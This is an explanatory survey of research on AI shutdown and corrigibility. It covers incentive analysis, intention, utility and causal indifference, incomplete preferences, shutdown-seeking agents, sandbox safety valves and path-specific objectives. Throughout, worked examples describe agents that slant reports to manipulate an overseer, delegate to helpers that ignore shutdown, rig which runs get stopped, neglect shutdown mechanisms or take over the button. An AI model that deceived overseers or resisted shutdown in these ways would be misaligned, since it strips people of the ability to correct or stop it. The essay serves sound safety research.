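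Everitt and colleagues observe that designers may want an AI system to have this incentive on its shutdown button. But making the agent obey at D2 also restores its control incentive on the order at D1, so an agent can have a desirable incentive on a variable at one decision and an undesirable incentive on the same variable at another.

A response incentive does not guarantee obedience either, because an agent rewarded for doing the opposite of every order would also have this incentive.

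Designers sometimes want to avoid a response incentive. Everitt and colleagues describe a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their diagram, race affects which high school an applicant attends, the school affects the applicant's education, and education affects grades. Gender affects none of these. The predictor has no response incentive on gender, because gender is nonrequisite. It can have one on race, even though it never sees race, because it sees the school. A response incentive on race means that every optimal predictor would make different predictions for some applicants if their race were different, which is a formal kind of unfairness. Removing the school from the predictor's inputs removes the incentive.

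### Influence as a side effect

An agent can change a variable without gaining anything by the change. Carey defines an *impact incentive* to cover all influence that comes with optimal behaviour, whether it serves the agent's objective or not. The definition requires a baseline policy π′, a measure of distance δ and a threshold c. An agent has an impact incentive on W if every optimal policy π satisfies

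E[δ(W<sup>π</sup>, W<sup>π′</sup>)] > c,

where W<sup>π</sup> is the value of W under the optimal policy and W<sup>π′</sup> its value under the baseline in the same circumstances. A diagram admits an impact incentive on W if the decision has a directed path to W and a directed path to a utility node. Unlike the criterion for a control incentive, this does not require a single path through W to the utility.

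Compared with frank reporting, the baseline in the reporting example, slanting changes the overseer's order in 30% of runs. The agent therefore has an impact incentive on the order for any threshold below 0.3. It also has an impact incentive on the human's payoff, which falls by 20 in those runs, or by 6 on average across all runs. It has no control incentive on that payoff, because no arrow leads from the payoff to the agent's reward, so the harm to the human is a side effect of the agent's influence on the order.

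An agent can influence the order as a side effect. Suppose the agent's reward is 10 whether the run continues or stops, but falls to 9 if it does the extra work of writing a frank report. It then slants the report, and the overseer again lets three faulty runs in ten continue. The agent would still get 10 if it slanted the report but the overseer decided as they would after a frank one. It therefore has no control incentive on the order, yet it does the human as much harm as the original agent.

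Some researchers have proposed *impact measures*, which penalise an agent for moving a variable away from a baseline. Suppose the designer subtracts 5 from the agent's reward in each run where the order differs from the one a frank report would have produced. Slanting changes the order in 30% of runs, so it now earns an average of 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 8.5. The agent therefore reports frankly and earns 9. But its reward now depends on the order. If it reported frankly and the overseer still decided as they would after a slanted report, it would earn an average of 9 − 0.3 × 5 = 7.5. As Carey points out, impact measures like this one remove the side effect by creating a control incentive.

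Carey recommends them where designers want to keep a variable near a known value despite disturbances. For example, designers may want a recommender system to protect its users from political extremism that other people promote. This aim is riskier for an overseer's decisions, which should change when a colleague warns of a fault. If the baseline didn't include the warning, the agent would have a reason to counteract it.

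The tutorial slides *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) contrast impact measures with *path-specific objectives*, which give the agent no credit for effects along chosen paths. An impact measure gives the agent a reason to prevent change, while a path-specific objective only removes its reason to cause change.

### Intention

Calling the human's loss a side effect suggests that the agent did not intend it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, give this idea a formal test. An agent intends to affect a variable if, once that variable is sure to take the value its action would give it, some alternative action is at least as good. For a chosen policy π, an alternative π′ and a set of variables Y, the condition is

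E<sub>π</sub>[U] ≤ E<sub>π′</sub>[U<sub>Y<sub>π</sub></sub>].

The set must also be minimal, so that no smaller set satisfies the condition.

The original reporting agent slants its report and earns 8. If it reported frankly but the overseer decided as they would after a slanted report, it would earn 9. The agent would therefore report frankly if that decision were guaranteed, so it intends to influence the overseer's order. It does not intend the human's loss, because fixing the human's payoff at its value under slanting would not make the agent prefer frank reporting. The agent's reward does not depend on that payoff, so frank reporting would still earn 6.

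Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat blame separately from intention. Their degree of blameworthiness starts from how much more likely an action makes a bad outcome than an alternative would, and shrinks if the alternative is more burdensome. Slanting lets a faulty run continue with probability 0.3, compared with 0 for frank reporting. Frank reporting takes the agent no extra effort in the original example, so the agent's degree of blameworthiness for that outcome is 0.3, even though it does not intend the loss.

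The condition uses a set of variables because an agent can have several reasons for an action. In the earlier example, a frank report takes extra work. If the agent is paid only for runs that continue, slanting earns 9 and frank reporting earns 5. Frank reporting would earn 8 if the overseer gave the same orders as after a slanted report, and 6 if it took no extra work. Only both changes together would bring it up to 9, the same as slanting. So if the diagram gives the work its own node, the agent intends to affect both the order and the amount of work.

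Whether an outcome counts as intended can also depend on which alternatives are considered. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both outcomes if the alternative is not working, but he intends only to impress his girlfriend if the alternative is another job that pays the same and would please his parents.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) refines the definition so that it identifies particular outcomes in particular circumstances. The refined definition holds a variable fixed only in chosen settings of the exogenous variables, and requires the set of settings to be minimal too. In the reporting example, each of the three kinds of run can be treated as one setting. Holding the order fixed in runs with a fault that a slanted report would hide is enough to raise the payoff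 from frank reporting to 9. The agent therefore intentionally causes the order to continue in those runs, but not in fault-free runs, which the overseer would have allowed anyway.

This refinement addresses a fault they find in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, which says that an agent intends to bring about a specific outcome only if that outcome is the best one possible under the agent's policy. Suppose a recommender system earns its highest reward when a user falls asleep with the app running, but it cannot make anyone fall asleep. The older definition implies that the only viewing the system intends is viewing while the user is asleep, whereas the newer one implies that it intends only the viewing it causes.

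Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same graphical criterion as a control incentive, a directed path from the decision through the variable to a utility node. The two can still differ in a particular model. When slanting costs 4, the agent reports frankly and earns 6, yet it still has a control incentive on the order. The test for intention is whether the agent would do at least as well by slanting if the orders were fixed at those that follow a frank report. It would earn only 6 − 4 = 2, so the orders are not its reason for being frank. Fixing the cost of slanting at zero as well does not change this, because removing the cost alone would make slanting worth 9. The agent is frank to avoid the cost of slanting, and it accepts the stops that follow.

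Carey calls this kind of intention additive, because the test gives the alternative action an effect it would otherwise lack. He also defines a subtractive kind, which requires that the chosen action do no better than the alternative once the effect is taken away. The original agent meets this condition too, since slanting with the orders that follow a frank report earns 5, less than the 6 it would earn by being frank. A control incentive involves the same calculation but requires only that the 5 differ from 8.

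Intention also depends on what the agent believes. If the agent wrongly believed nobody read its reports, it would not slant them to influence anyone, but a control incentive would still exist in its actual environment. Because a trained system's beliefs are hard to examine, Ward and colleagues add a behavioural definition of intention. An observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. This definition agrees with the one based on beliefs if the agent is optimal under every such intervention and departs from the alternative policy only for a strict gain.

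Ward and colleagues tested their definition of intention on GPT-4. When told to make a user say "banana", GPT-4 hinted at the fruit, but it stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned bananas. Another trial was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the name may have changed how it balanced helpfulness against harmlessness. The same problem would affect a test for intention to influence an overseer. If an agent changed its report after learning that its run already had approval, the news might have affected something other than its motive.

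### Informing and manipulating

A control incentive can be benign, as when an agent's reward is the human's payoff. The table compares the original agent with this one, with the penalty for slanting removed.

| | Agent that receives 10 for a continued run | Agent that receives the human's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Frank report | 6 | 6 |
| Slanted report | 8 | 0 |
| Best report, with the orders that follow the other style | 5 | 0 |
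| Other report, with the orders that follow the best style | 9 | 6 |
| Value of control of H | 2 | 0 |
| Orders that differ from those after a frank report | 30% | none |

Both agents have a control incentive on the overseer's decision and intend to influence it. A control incentive therefore shows that an agent's influence on the overseer matters to its objective, but not whether the agent will use that influence to inform or to manipulate. The tutorial by Carey, Fox and Everitt models "unethical influence" with control incentives or intent, but neither is unethical in itself.

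Value of control distinguishes the two agents here only because the overseer makes the right decision after every frank report. If the overseer sometimes overlooked a "worrying" report, the second agent would also gain by taking over the decision.

The last row separates them because its baseline is already based on frank reporting as the proper standard. Without any report, the overseer's best choice would be to stop every run, since continuing would be worth −2 on average. Compared with this no-report baseline, frank reporting changes 60% of orders. An impact measure can reflect a judgement about which influence is legitimate, but the designer has to make that judgement when choosing the baseline.

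A more promising way to distinguish the two agents is to ask which outcome each intends. Ward and colleagues note that the traditional definition of lying includes an intention to deceive. If the diagram has a node for what the overseer believes, both agents aim to influence it, but the original agent intends the overseer to believe that some faulty runs are sound, while the second intends the overseer to recognise those faults.

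This distinction identifies deception, which is only one form of manipulation. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender system that earns 1 whenever a user watches what it shows. The user watches anything that matches their taste and anything addictive, so the system can do equally well by matching the user's taste or by always showing addictive content. They call the first policy helpful and the second manipulative. Both aim to make the user watch, and neither needs to give the user a false belief.

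They also model a hypothetical user who is not tempted by addictive content. With that user, the helpful policy still earns 1 and the manipulative one earns 0. They use this case only to illustrate an intervention, but it suggests testing whether the influence would still work on someone without the weakness it exploits. For the reporting agent, the test might use an overseer who knows which style the agent used. A frank report would affect that overseer just as before, but a slanted one would give them no reason to let any run continue. The test requires a model of the less susceptible person. That model is fairly easy to supply for an overseer reading a report about faults, but much harder for a user whose tastes change with what they watch, because the designer must first decide which tastes to treat as the user's own.

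## Indifference to the shutdown instruction

A designer may be unable to tell good influence on an overseer from bad, but could instead build an agent that gains nothing by making a stop more or less likely. In the reporting example, a reward of 10 whether the run continues or stops has this effect, but only because every continued run yields exactly 10. More generally, indifference methods adjust the reward for a stopped run to match what the agent would have received if the run had continued.

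### Compensation for being stopped

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines people running an AI whose motives they do not understand. One of them holds a detonator, ready to blow up the AI at the first sign of defection. An AI with goals of its own would have reason to seize the explosives, or to control the person, before doing anything else. If it valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, it would lose that reason, and a plan that ignored the detonator would be simpler. The AI might still defect, but people could then destroy it.

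Armstrong gets this result by correcting the AI's utility function u after the fact. Take an event X with two outcomes, such as a quantum measurement wired to the explosives, where X = 1 sets them off. Among the possible worlds that share the same history up to that moment, let E<sub>1</sub> be those where X = 1 and E<sub>0</sub> those where X = 0. Utility stays as it was in E<sub>0</sub>. In E<sub>1</sub> it becomes

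u − U(E<sub>1</sub>) + U(E<sub>0</sub>),

where U(E) is the average utility of the worlds in E. Both groups now have the same average, so a change in the probability of an explosion makes no difference to the AI. The designers need access to the utility function, but they do not have to understand what it rewards. They probably could not sort the possible worlds themselves, however, and Armstrong warns that leaving this to the AI is potentially dangerous.

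Soares and colleagues apply the same correction to a shutdown button that people press. Call the ordinary part of their agent's utility R<sup>N</sup> and the shutdown part R<sup>S</sup>, and write a for what the agent does at D1, before the order. The agent receives

- R<sup>N</sup> if H = 1
- R<sup>S</sup> + f(a) if H = 0

with the compensating term

f(a) = E[R<sup>N</sup> | H = 1; a] − E[R<sup>S</sup> | H = 0; a].

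The first part of f gives the agent the reward it would have expected if the run had continued. The second part subtracts the reward it expects from R<sup>S</sup>, so that a large reward for shutting down doesn't give it an incentive to provoke a shutdown.

When the order to stop arrives, the agent has already chosen a, so f(a) is a constant. The agent's best option is then to maximise R<sup>S</sup>, which means shutting down. This also keeps the definition from being circular, because f depends on how the agent responds to a stop, and that response does not depend on f.

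Before the order, the agent's expected reward for a is

P(H = 1) · E[R<sup>N</sup> | H = 1; a] + P(H = 0) · (E[R<sup>S</sup> | H = 0; a] + f(a)).

Substituting for f turns the second bracket into E[R<sup>N</sup> | H = 1; a], the same quantity as in the first term. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the whole expression reduces to that quantity. Until it sees the order, the agent therefore acts exactly like one that pursues its normal task believing that nobody will stop it.

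In the reporting example, let R<sup>N</sup> be 10 for a continued run, minus 1 if the agent slants its report, and let R<sup>S</sup> be 0 if everything shuts down and −k if anything keeps running. The compensation is 10 for a frank report and 9 for a slanted one. The agent therefore expects 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 10 from reporting frankly and 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 9 = 9 from slanting. It reports frankly, and the human's expected payoff is 6 instead of 0.

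This is better than a fixed compensation of 10 because if the agent learns before it chooses that this particular run would be worth 11, the compensation also becomes 11. Soares and colleagues point out that in a long interaction, the designer has to recalculate the compensation for every sequence of actions and observations.

Carey and Everitt's pseudocode for this method differs from the original in one symbol. Its last line gives the agent a reward of R<sup>N</sup> + f after an order to stop, where Soares and colleagues have R<sup>S</sup> + f. Taken literally, Carey and Everitt's version would give the agent no reason to obey, since it would maximise R<sup>N</sup> whatever the order. Their description and proof both use the shutdown reward after an order to stop, so the line is almost certainly a misprint.

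### Helpers, bad news and neglected buttons

Suppose the reporting agent has a third option, which is to report frankly and hand the task to a helper program that does the work better and raises the reward to 12. The helper ignores shutdown orders, so it keeps running if the overseer stops the agent. R<sup>S</sup> includes a penalty of k when this happens, and the designer can make k as large as they like. With k = 1,000, a stop after delegation brings −1,000 from R<sup>S</sup> and compensation of 12 + 1,000, for a total of 12. Delegation therefore scores 12 whether or not the overseer orders a stop. Frank reporting without the helper scores 10, so the agent delegates. The human's expected payoff falls to −2, because the helper completes the faulty runs too.

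Soares and colleagues prove that this happens for any penalty and any gain, however small. In their example, an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site would not accept the slightest delay to its project to make the machines halt on command. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, traces the fault to the minus sign in front of the shutdown utility. Anything that makes a shutdown go worse raises the compensation by the same amount, so the agent behaves as though it had no shutdown utility. An agent able to rewrite its own code would have no reason to keep the part that shuts it down.

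The second failure is that the agent can gain by controlling which runs are stopped. Suppose the agent's task gives a reward of 20 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, with equal chances, and the overseer stops one run in ten at random. The agent's expected reward is 10. If the agent builds a device that triggers a stop order whenever the task fails, only successful runs continue, so E[R<sup>N</sup> | H = 1] rises to 20. The compensation for a stopped run rises with it, so the agent expects 20 whether or not the run is stopped, even though the task still fails half the time.

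Soares and colleagues call this managing the news, a phrase from the philosopher David Lewis's criticism of evidential decision theory, which rates an action by how good the news of it would be. In their example, a coin toss pays 10 on heads and 0 on tails, and the agent raises its expected utility from 5 to 10 by building a small arm that presses the button on tails. A device like that is fairly harmless, but an agent that can't reach its own button might commit itself to doing damage whenever a task goes badly, so that people stop it. If its overseers tended to stop it after what it counts as good news, it would have a reason to change them.

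Carey and Everitt write that indifference methods remove the instrumental control incentive on the instruction. This holds in the reporting example, where the agent gets 10 under either set of orders, but the device is a counterexample for utility indifference. If the device is built and the compensation is 20, the agent would get 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11 under the orders it would have received without the device. This differs from the 20 it gets under the actual orders, so the agent has a control incentive on the order. Although the agent is indifferent to how often the overseer stops it, its payoff depends heavily on which runs the overseer stops.

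Armstrong's original scheme was less vulnerable to this problem. He recommended a quantum measurement as the trigger partly because its probability stays fixed whatever else happens. An overseer's order is useful as a safeguard only if it depends on what happens, and an agent can exploit that dependence.

The third failure is neglect. Suppose the mechanism that carries out a shutdown needs servicing. The agent scores 9.9 if it services the mechanism and 10 if it doesn't, so it lets the mechanism decay. It also has no reason to keep the overseer informed. It reported frankly above only because slanting the report would have lowered its score by 1. If frank reports took more work than slanted ones, it would slant them, as would an agent with a fixed reward of 10.

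### Causal indifference

The agent benefits from delegating because the compensation cancels the shutdown utility. A designer could drop the compensation and give the two cases fixed weights, say 0.75 for continuing and 0.25 for stopping, whatever the agent does to the real probabilities. The agent would then care about both cases and would have no reason to make either more likely. Arbital shows that this does not fix the second failure. The agent could buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and act as if this gave it a 75% chance of winning. This happens because the agent still calculates the expected utility of continuing by treating the unpressed button as evidence that the ticket won.

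Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed replacing the observation with an intervention. In the form that Carey and Everitt call causal indifference, the agent chooses its policy to maximise

E[R<sup>N</sup> | do(H = 1)] + E[R<sup>S</sup> | do(H = 0)].

The agent plans for two scenarios, one where someone sets the instruction to "continue" and one where someone sets it to "stop". It gives no weight to its own influence on the instruction in either scenario. Carey and Everitt describe the method as a special case of a path-specific objective, with the path from D1 to H cut.

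The device that triggers a stop on failure is now useless, because under do(H = 1) the run continues whether or not the task has failed, so the task is worth 10 with or without the device. Delegating to the helper earns 12 under do(H = 1), but under do(H = 0) the helper keeps running and incurs the penalty k, for a total of 12 − k. Frank reporting without the helper earns 10 under do(H = 1) and 0 under do(H = 0), so delegation scores worse whenever k exceeds 2.

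| What the agent does | Utility indifference | Causal indifference |
|---|---|---|
| Reports frankly | 10 | 10 |
| Slants its report, at a cost of 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Reports frankly and delegates to the helper | 12 | 12 − k |
| Attempts the risky task | 10 | 10 |
| Attempts it with a device that triggers a stop on failure | 20 | 10 |
| Services the shutdown mechanism, at a cost of 0.1 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Lets the mechanism decay | 10 | 10 − k |

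The threshold of 2 assumes that both orders have equal weight. In *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, Taylor (2016) gives the normal task a weight of q and the shutdown utility a weight of 1 − q. Delegation then scores 12q − (1 − q)k and frank reporting scores 10q, so the penalty k must exceed 2q/(1 − q) for frank reporting to score higher. This threshold is 2 when q is 0.5 and 18 when q is 0.9, and it grows without limit as q approaches 1. Taylor notes that a q very close to 1 gives a variant of utility indifference, which fits the earlier result that no penalty is large enough for a utility-indifferent agent.

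Choosing an enormous k to be safe has a drawback. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else might spend significant resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, nevertheless argue for the extreme case, a model in which obeying a shutdown instruction takes strict priority over the task, so that no amount of success at the task can make up for evading the instruction. This priority determines how the agent responds once the instruction is given. An agent that persuades its overseer not to give the instruction has not evaded it, so the model would also have to cover what the agent does beforehand.

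Causal indifference gives the agent a reason to maintain whatever lies between the order and the actual shutdown, including its helpers, but not anything that comes before the order. The overseer's information comes before the order, as does the wire from the overseer's desk to the button if H stands for the button going down. An agent for which frank reporting takes more effort will therefore still slant its reports, because slanted reporting scores 10 and frank reporting scores 9.

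Carey and Everitt construct a case of this type in which both methods fail. The overseer wants the system to shut down half the time and gives the correct instruction unless manipulated. The agent gets a small extra reward for the manipulation itself. Under both methods, it manipulates the overseer and then obeys whatever instruction it receives. The overseer's expected utility is −1/4, compared with 0 if the system simply shut down. Indifference leads to human control only under further assumptions, chiefly that an agent indifferent to the instruction will leave the overseer able to judge when shutdown is needed.

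### Bad bets and a second line of defence

Taylor's post describes a way to build the interventions into an ordinary utility function. The designer makes a hidden random choice among three cases. With a tiny probability ε, a concealed mechanism keeps the button from going down even if someone pushes it. With the same probability, another mechanism pushes it down automatically. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent's utility counts only the two rare cases, using the normal utility function in the first and the shutdown utility in the second. Pushing or guarding the button makes no difference in those cases, so the agent has no reason to do either. It does have a reason to gather resources early and delay important decisions until it learns which utility function it will serve.

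The agent plans for cases that almost never occur, and in those cases the button has nothing to do with what people want. Taylor identifies two bad consequences.

One weakness is that the agent will accept foolish bets. In the reporting example, suppose someone offers it a bet that takes a stake of 1 and pays 5 if the run continues after a "worrying" report. Frank reports are "worrying" in 40% of runs, and under do(H = 1) all of those runs continue, so the agent values the bet at 0.4 × 5 − 1 = 1 and takes it. In reality the overseer stops every run with a "worrying" report, so the agent always loses its stake. An agent with utility indifference would turn down that bet, since it considers only runs that the overseer really allows, but it has a similar weakness. It would accept a bet that pays 0.1 if the run continues and loses 5 if it stops. The true expected value of that bet is 0.6 × 0.1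 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.94, but all the losses fall in stopped runs, for which the agent expects full compensation.

The other consequence, which Taylor credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with noticing, is more serious. If people press the button and nothing happens, they will try to stop the agent some other way, such as with bombs, in Taylor's example. The agent cares about doing its normal task exactly when the button has failed, so it prefers a policy that keeps people from doing so, for instance by manipulating them psychologically in advance.

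In the reporting example, suppose that an overseer who reads a "worrying" report and then sees the run continue will cut the power, so the agent gets no reward for that run. Under do(H = 1), the expected reward for frank reporting is now only 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the overseer cuts the power in the other 40% of runs. The expected reward for slanting is 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8. These are the same scores as for the original agent, which had no indifference built in, so the incentive to slant has fully returned. Causal indifference blocks the path through the order, but the report also affects the reward through the power switch.

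A designer could ask people not to use the power switch when the button fails, but that would mean giving up a backup so that the main safeguard works. Taylor considers the equivalent promise about bombs and finds it brittle and unrealistic. Taylor suspects that the problem comes from using a causal counterfactual at all, but is quite unsure whether any version of indifference can work without one. Conditioning on the real order avoids the problem in this example, because an overseer who allows a run has read a "clear" report and does not want to cut the power. However, conditioning also gave the agent its incentive to manage the news.

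### Preferences with gaps

Thornley proposes giving up completeness instead of balancing the rewards. His agent has no preference between a long run and a short one, but it isn't indifferent between them either. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, an online post, explains why the difference matters. Designers want the agent to work to turn a poor result into a good one when the run continues, but not to work to replace either result with a shutdown, or a shutdown with either result. By the reasoning of Thornley's second theorem, an exactly indifferent agent can't behave this way, but one with incomplete preferences can.

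The post's main objection is that an agent can exploit gaps in its own preferences, a problem known as trammelling. Suppose the overseer would stop 40% of runs, and the other 60% would split equally between good and poor results. The agent could get itself stopped in the 30% of runs that were heading for a poor result. It could then prevent the stop in an equal number of runs that the overseer wanted to end, and steer those to a good result. The agent is still stopped in 40% of runs, and every run that continues now ends well. This is a pure improvement by the agent's own preferences, but the agent achieves it by taking control of the shutdown button. The trick resembles managing the news, since the agent chooses which runs are stopped without changing how often stops occur.

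In a comment on the post, Thornley replies with a further principle called Timestep Dominance. Roughly, the agent compares two options separately for each moment at which a shutdown might come, and rejects an option that does worse at some of those moments and better at none. Suppose blocking the button uses up the first step of a run. An agent that leaves the button alone earns 1 in the first step and 2 in the second, if there is a second, while one that blocks it earns 0 and then 2. Leaving the button alone scores 1 against 0 if the shutdown comes early, and 3 against 2 if it comes late. The agent therefore rejects blocking, however much blocking would raise the chance of a late shutdown. Thornley argues that trammelling can fill gaps in the agent's preferences but cannot overturn a strict preference like this one.

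In the reporting example, Timestep Dominance favours a frank report over a slanted one, because frankness gives the agent 0 rather than −1 if the run is stopped and 10 rather than 9 if it continues. Thornley recognises that the argument depends on resistance using up some of the agent's resources, and he expects it to take time, energy or computing power. When the frank report uses more of these resources, the slanted report gives the agent more in both cases, and Timestep Dominance does no more than the indifference methods to keep the overseer informed.

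### Shutdown as the agent's goal

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose an agent that wants to be shut down. People keep the off button out of its reach and offer to shut it down in return for useful work. If the agent becomes capable enough to escape their control, it uses its new abilities to shut itself down, so its goal works as a tripwire for dangerous capabilities.

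Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, describes a design in which the AI sits inside two nested sandboxes with an off switch between them. The designers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can and the inner one deliberately weak, so that any ability that would worry them is enough to break out of it. For example, if they fear that the AI might gain unrestricted access to the web, they can set up a public page that opens the inner sandbox when the AI visits it. An AI without such abilities can't reach the switch, so it falls back on a secondary objective, the work people want from it. Unlike a button that people press, this safeguard does not require them to recognise the danger, or to give up a profitable system once they have recognised it, so slanted reports would not disable it.

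The main objection, which Soares and colleagues raised against setting the shutdown utility too high, is that the agent gains by provoking a stop. The reporting agent that receives 20 for a stopped run and 10 for a continued one averages 14 by being frank. If it could make every report "worrying" by exaggerating faults, and lost 1 by doing so, it would receive 19, and the human would lose the benefit of all the good runs. An agent that found exaggeration ineffective might turn to threats or real harm. Goldstein and Robinson discuss this objection at length and argue that it is not so serious.

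Conitzer adds several difficulties. The AI might make large changes to the world first so that its shutdown could not fail, or create other AI systems to make sure it stayed off. Training might not instil the intended goal. Even if everything worked, people might respond to a shutdown by switching the system back on inside a stronger inner sandbox, and keep doing so until it had abilities they had never thought to test for.

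## Path-specific objectives

Causal indifference makes an agent disregard its effect on the shutdown order. A designer can apply the same idea to anything else the agent might exploit, such as the overseer's beliefs or a user's political opinions. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives a general method. The designer lists the variables that the agent should not use as a means to its ends, estimates how they would develop if the agent took some default action, and scores every action as if they had developed that way. The agent can still affect these variables, but those effects no longer change its score.

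### Delicate and robust state

Farquhar and colleagues divide the agent's environment into *delicate* and *robust* state. Delicate state is both subtle, meaning designers find it hard to specify a reward for it, and manipulable, meaning deliberate influence can easily do harm. The rest is robust state, which the agent may use freely.

A variable might be subtle for several reasons. There may be no ethical ranking of people's political beliefs, or it may be wrong to write one down. Designers may have a ranking in mind but describe it badly. The agent may be able to alter the mechanism that enforces the reward. The law may forbid the reward, as when a trading agent would profit by deliberately moving a market price. Finally, designers may have divided up roles on purpose, as when a judge applies the law without regard to the political consequences.

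The overseer's decision fits the last description. Designers appoint an overseer because they can't say in advance which runs should stop, and they want someone other than the agent to judge. In the reporting example, the delicate state therefore consists of the order H and the overseer's beliefs about the run. The report and the fault belong to the robust state.

Leaving the delicate variables out of the reward is not enough, because the original reporting agent slants its report even though it is not rewarded for what the overseer believes.

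A third property, *stability*, determines whether removing the incentive makes the agent safe. A delicate state is stable if influence that isn't aimed at it is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens when someone presses the right spots but survives clumsy handling. They also draw on the distinction between safety and security in computing. A system that makes users type out a command before it deletes their files protects them from accidents but not from an intruder. Path-specific objectives suit the opposite case, in which accidents are already unlikely and deliberate interference is the danger.

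### How the objective works

The method uses Pearl's definition of a *path-specific effect*, which compares a candidate action a with a default action ā. Only chosen arrows in the diagram carry the effect of a. Each variable receives, through the chosen arrows, the values that follow from a and, through the others, the values that would have followed from ā in the same circumstances. The path-specific effect of a is the difference between the resulting outcome and the outcome of taking ā.

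In the reporting example, we take frank reporting as the default and drop the arrow from the report to the overseer's beliefs. The agent still incurs the penalty of 1 for slanting, but the overseer forms the beliefs and gives the orders that would have followed a frank report. The path-specific effect of slanting is then −1, the same as the direct effect calculated earlier.

Farquhar and colleagues define the path-specific objective for an action as its path-specific effect on the agent's total reward. They prove that when the dropped arrows cut the action off from every delicate variable, this objective equals, up to a constant,

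U<sub>a, Z<sub>ā</sub></sub>,

which is the reward the agent would collect by taking a if the delicate variables Z took the values they would have had under ā. The constant is the reward expected from the default, and since it is the same for every action, it doesn't affect the agent's choice. With frank reporting as the default, H keeps its 0.6 chance of "continue" whatever the agent does. The objective scores frank reporting at 6 and slanting at 5, so the agent reports frankly.

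The formal setting has many time steps. At each step, the new robust and delicate states depend on the old ones and on the agent's action. To score the present action, the designer fixes the policy that the agent expects to follow later, which leaves a single decision to analyse. The designer then removes the arrows to later delicate states from both actions and robust states. If the arrows from robust states stayed, an action could still influence the overseer through the report.

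Once both kinds are gone, no directed path leads from the action to any delicate variable, so by the graphical criterion the agent cannot have a control incentive on any part of the delicate state. The arrows from the delicate state to the reward remain.

This proof applies to the modified diagram, in which the overseer always reacts as if to the default. In the real environment, the order still decides whether the run continues. The modified diagram is still the right one for predicting the agent's behaviour, because training makes the agent optimal for the reward calculated there. If someone later trained the agent on its actual reward, the incentive could return. The proof also holds when the agent can't observe the whole state, but the designer must then calculate the objective for the agent.

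The agent still observes the actual delicate state and can respond to it. It can therefore disregard its influence on the order when choosing D1 and still obey the order at D2, provided the reward for D2 favours obedience.

### Estimating what would have happened by default

The designer has to estimate the delicate state under the default, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to do it. The most principled is a *policy baseline*, where the designer chooses a policy they trust and simulates how the delicate state would develop under it. A *state baseline* instead uses a rule for how the delicate state tends to change on its own. The simplest is a *fixed state*, which assumes the delicate state keeps its present value. In every case, the estimate must not depend on anything the agent's action affects, because that would restore the incentive.

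The reporting example shows how the three differ. Under the policy baseline, the order is whatever a frank report on the same run would produce. For the state baseline, suppose the designer knows only that overseers allow 60% of runs, and draws the order at random at that rate. For the fixed state, suppose the overseer's standing order before any report is "continue". The last column assumes that the agent reports frankly and uses the bet from the discussion of causal indifference, which takes a stake of 1 and pays 5 if the run continues after a "worrying" report.

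| How the designer sets the order when scoring an action | Frank report | Slanted report | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual order (ordinary objective) | 6 | 8 | −1 |
| Policy baseline | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| State baseline | 6 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Fixed state | 10 | 9 | 1 |

Under all three baselines, frank reporting is the agent's better choice. The policy baseline is the only one under which the agent also turns down the bet, which always loses in reality. The other two baselines are cruder and remove the connection between the fault and the overseer's order, so the agent plans for runs that the overseer would never allow. When the baseline is a fixed order to continue, the bet has the same value as it did under causal indifference.

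The policy baseline is therefore worth having but hard to calculate. Apart from effects over a single time step, designers cannot in general learn path-specific effects from experiments, however many they run. Farquhar and colleagues rely on a theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) about variables that lie on both a kept path and a dropped path. The robust state after the agent's first action is such a variable, because it affects later rewards directly and also affects the later delicate state. The calculation needs the robust state to take the value that follows from a for its direct effect on rewards and the value that follows from ā for its effect on the delicate state, but a single run of an experiment can produce only one of these values.

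Suppose the agent has half finished a task when the overseer inspects it. The objective combines the reward from the work as it actually stands with the reaction the overseer would have had to the work in its default state. A single run can't provide both, because the work can be in only one condition. Comparing many runs doesn't solve the problem without further assumptions about how the overseer's reaction to the default work relates to the reward from the actual work.

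Unlike the experiment, a simulator has explicit functions and random draws. The designer can therefore run it once with the default action and record the delicate state, then run it again with the candidate action and the same random draws, replacing the delicate state with the recorded one. Applying this to an overseer requires simulating how a person would react to reports they never read. Farquhar and colleagues add that milder assumptions might at least bound the effect in some cases.

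Even if the designer's estimate is wrong, the agent has no incentive to influence the delicate state as long as the estimate contains no path from the action to that state. The error affects the agent's other choices instead, as with the bet.

### Earlier proposals in the same form

Farquhar and colleagues claim that their framework generalises six earlier lines of work. One is the recommender system that Carey and colleagues proposed in 2020. It is rewarded for the clicks that a model predicts from the user's original opinions, so it gains nothing by changing those opinions. In Farquhar and colleagues' terms, the opinions are a delicate state and the designer uses a fixed-state baseline. In another proposal, which also uses a fixed-state baseline, an agent judges future outcomes by its present reward function, so it gains nothing by altering that function. Two other proposals, counterfactual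 reward and decoupled approval, correspond to policy baselines.

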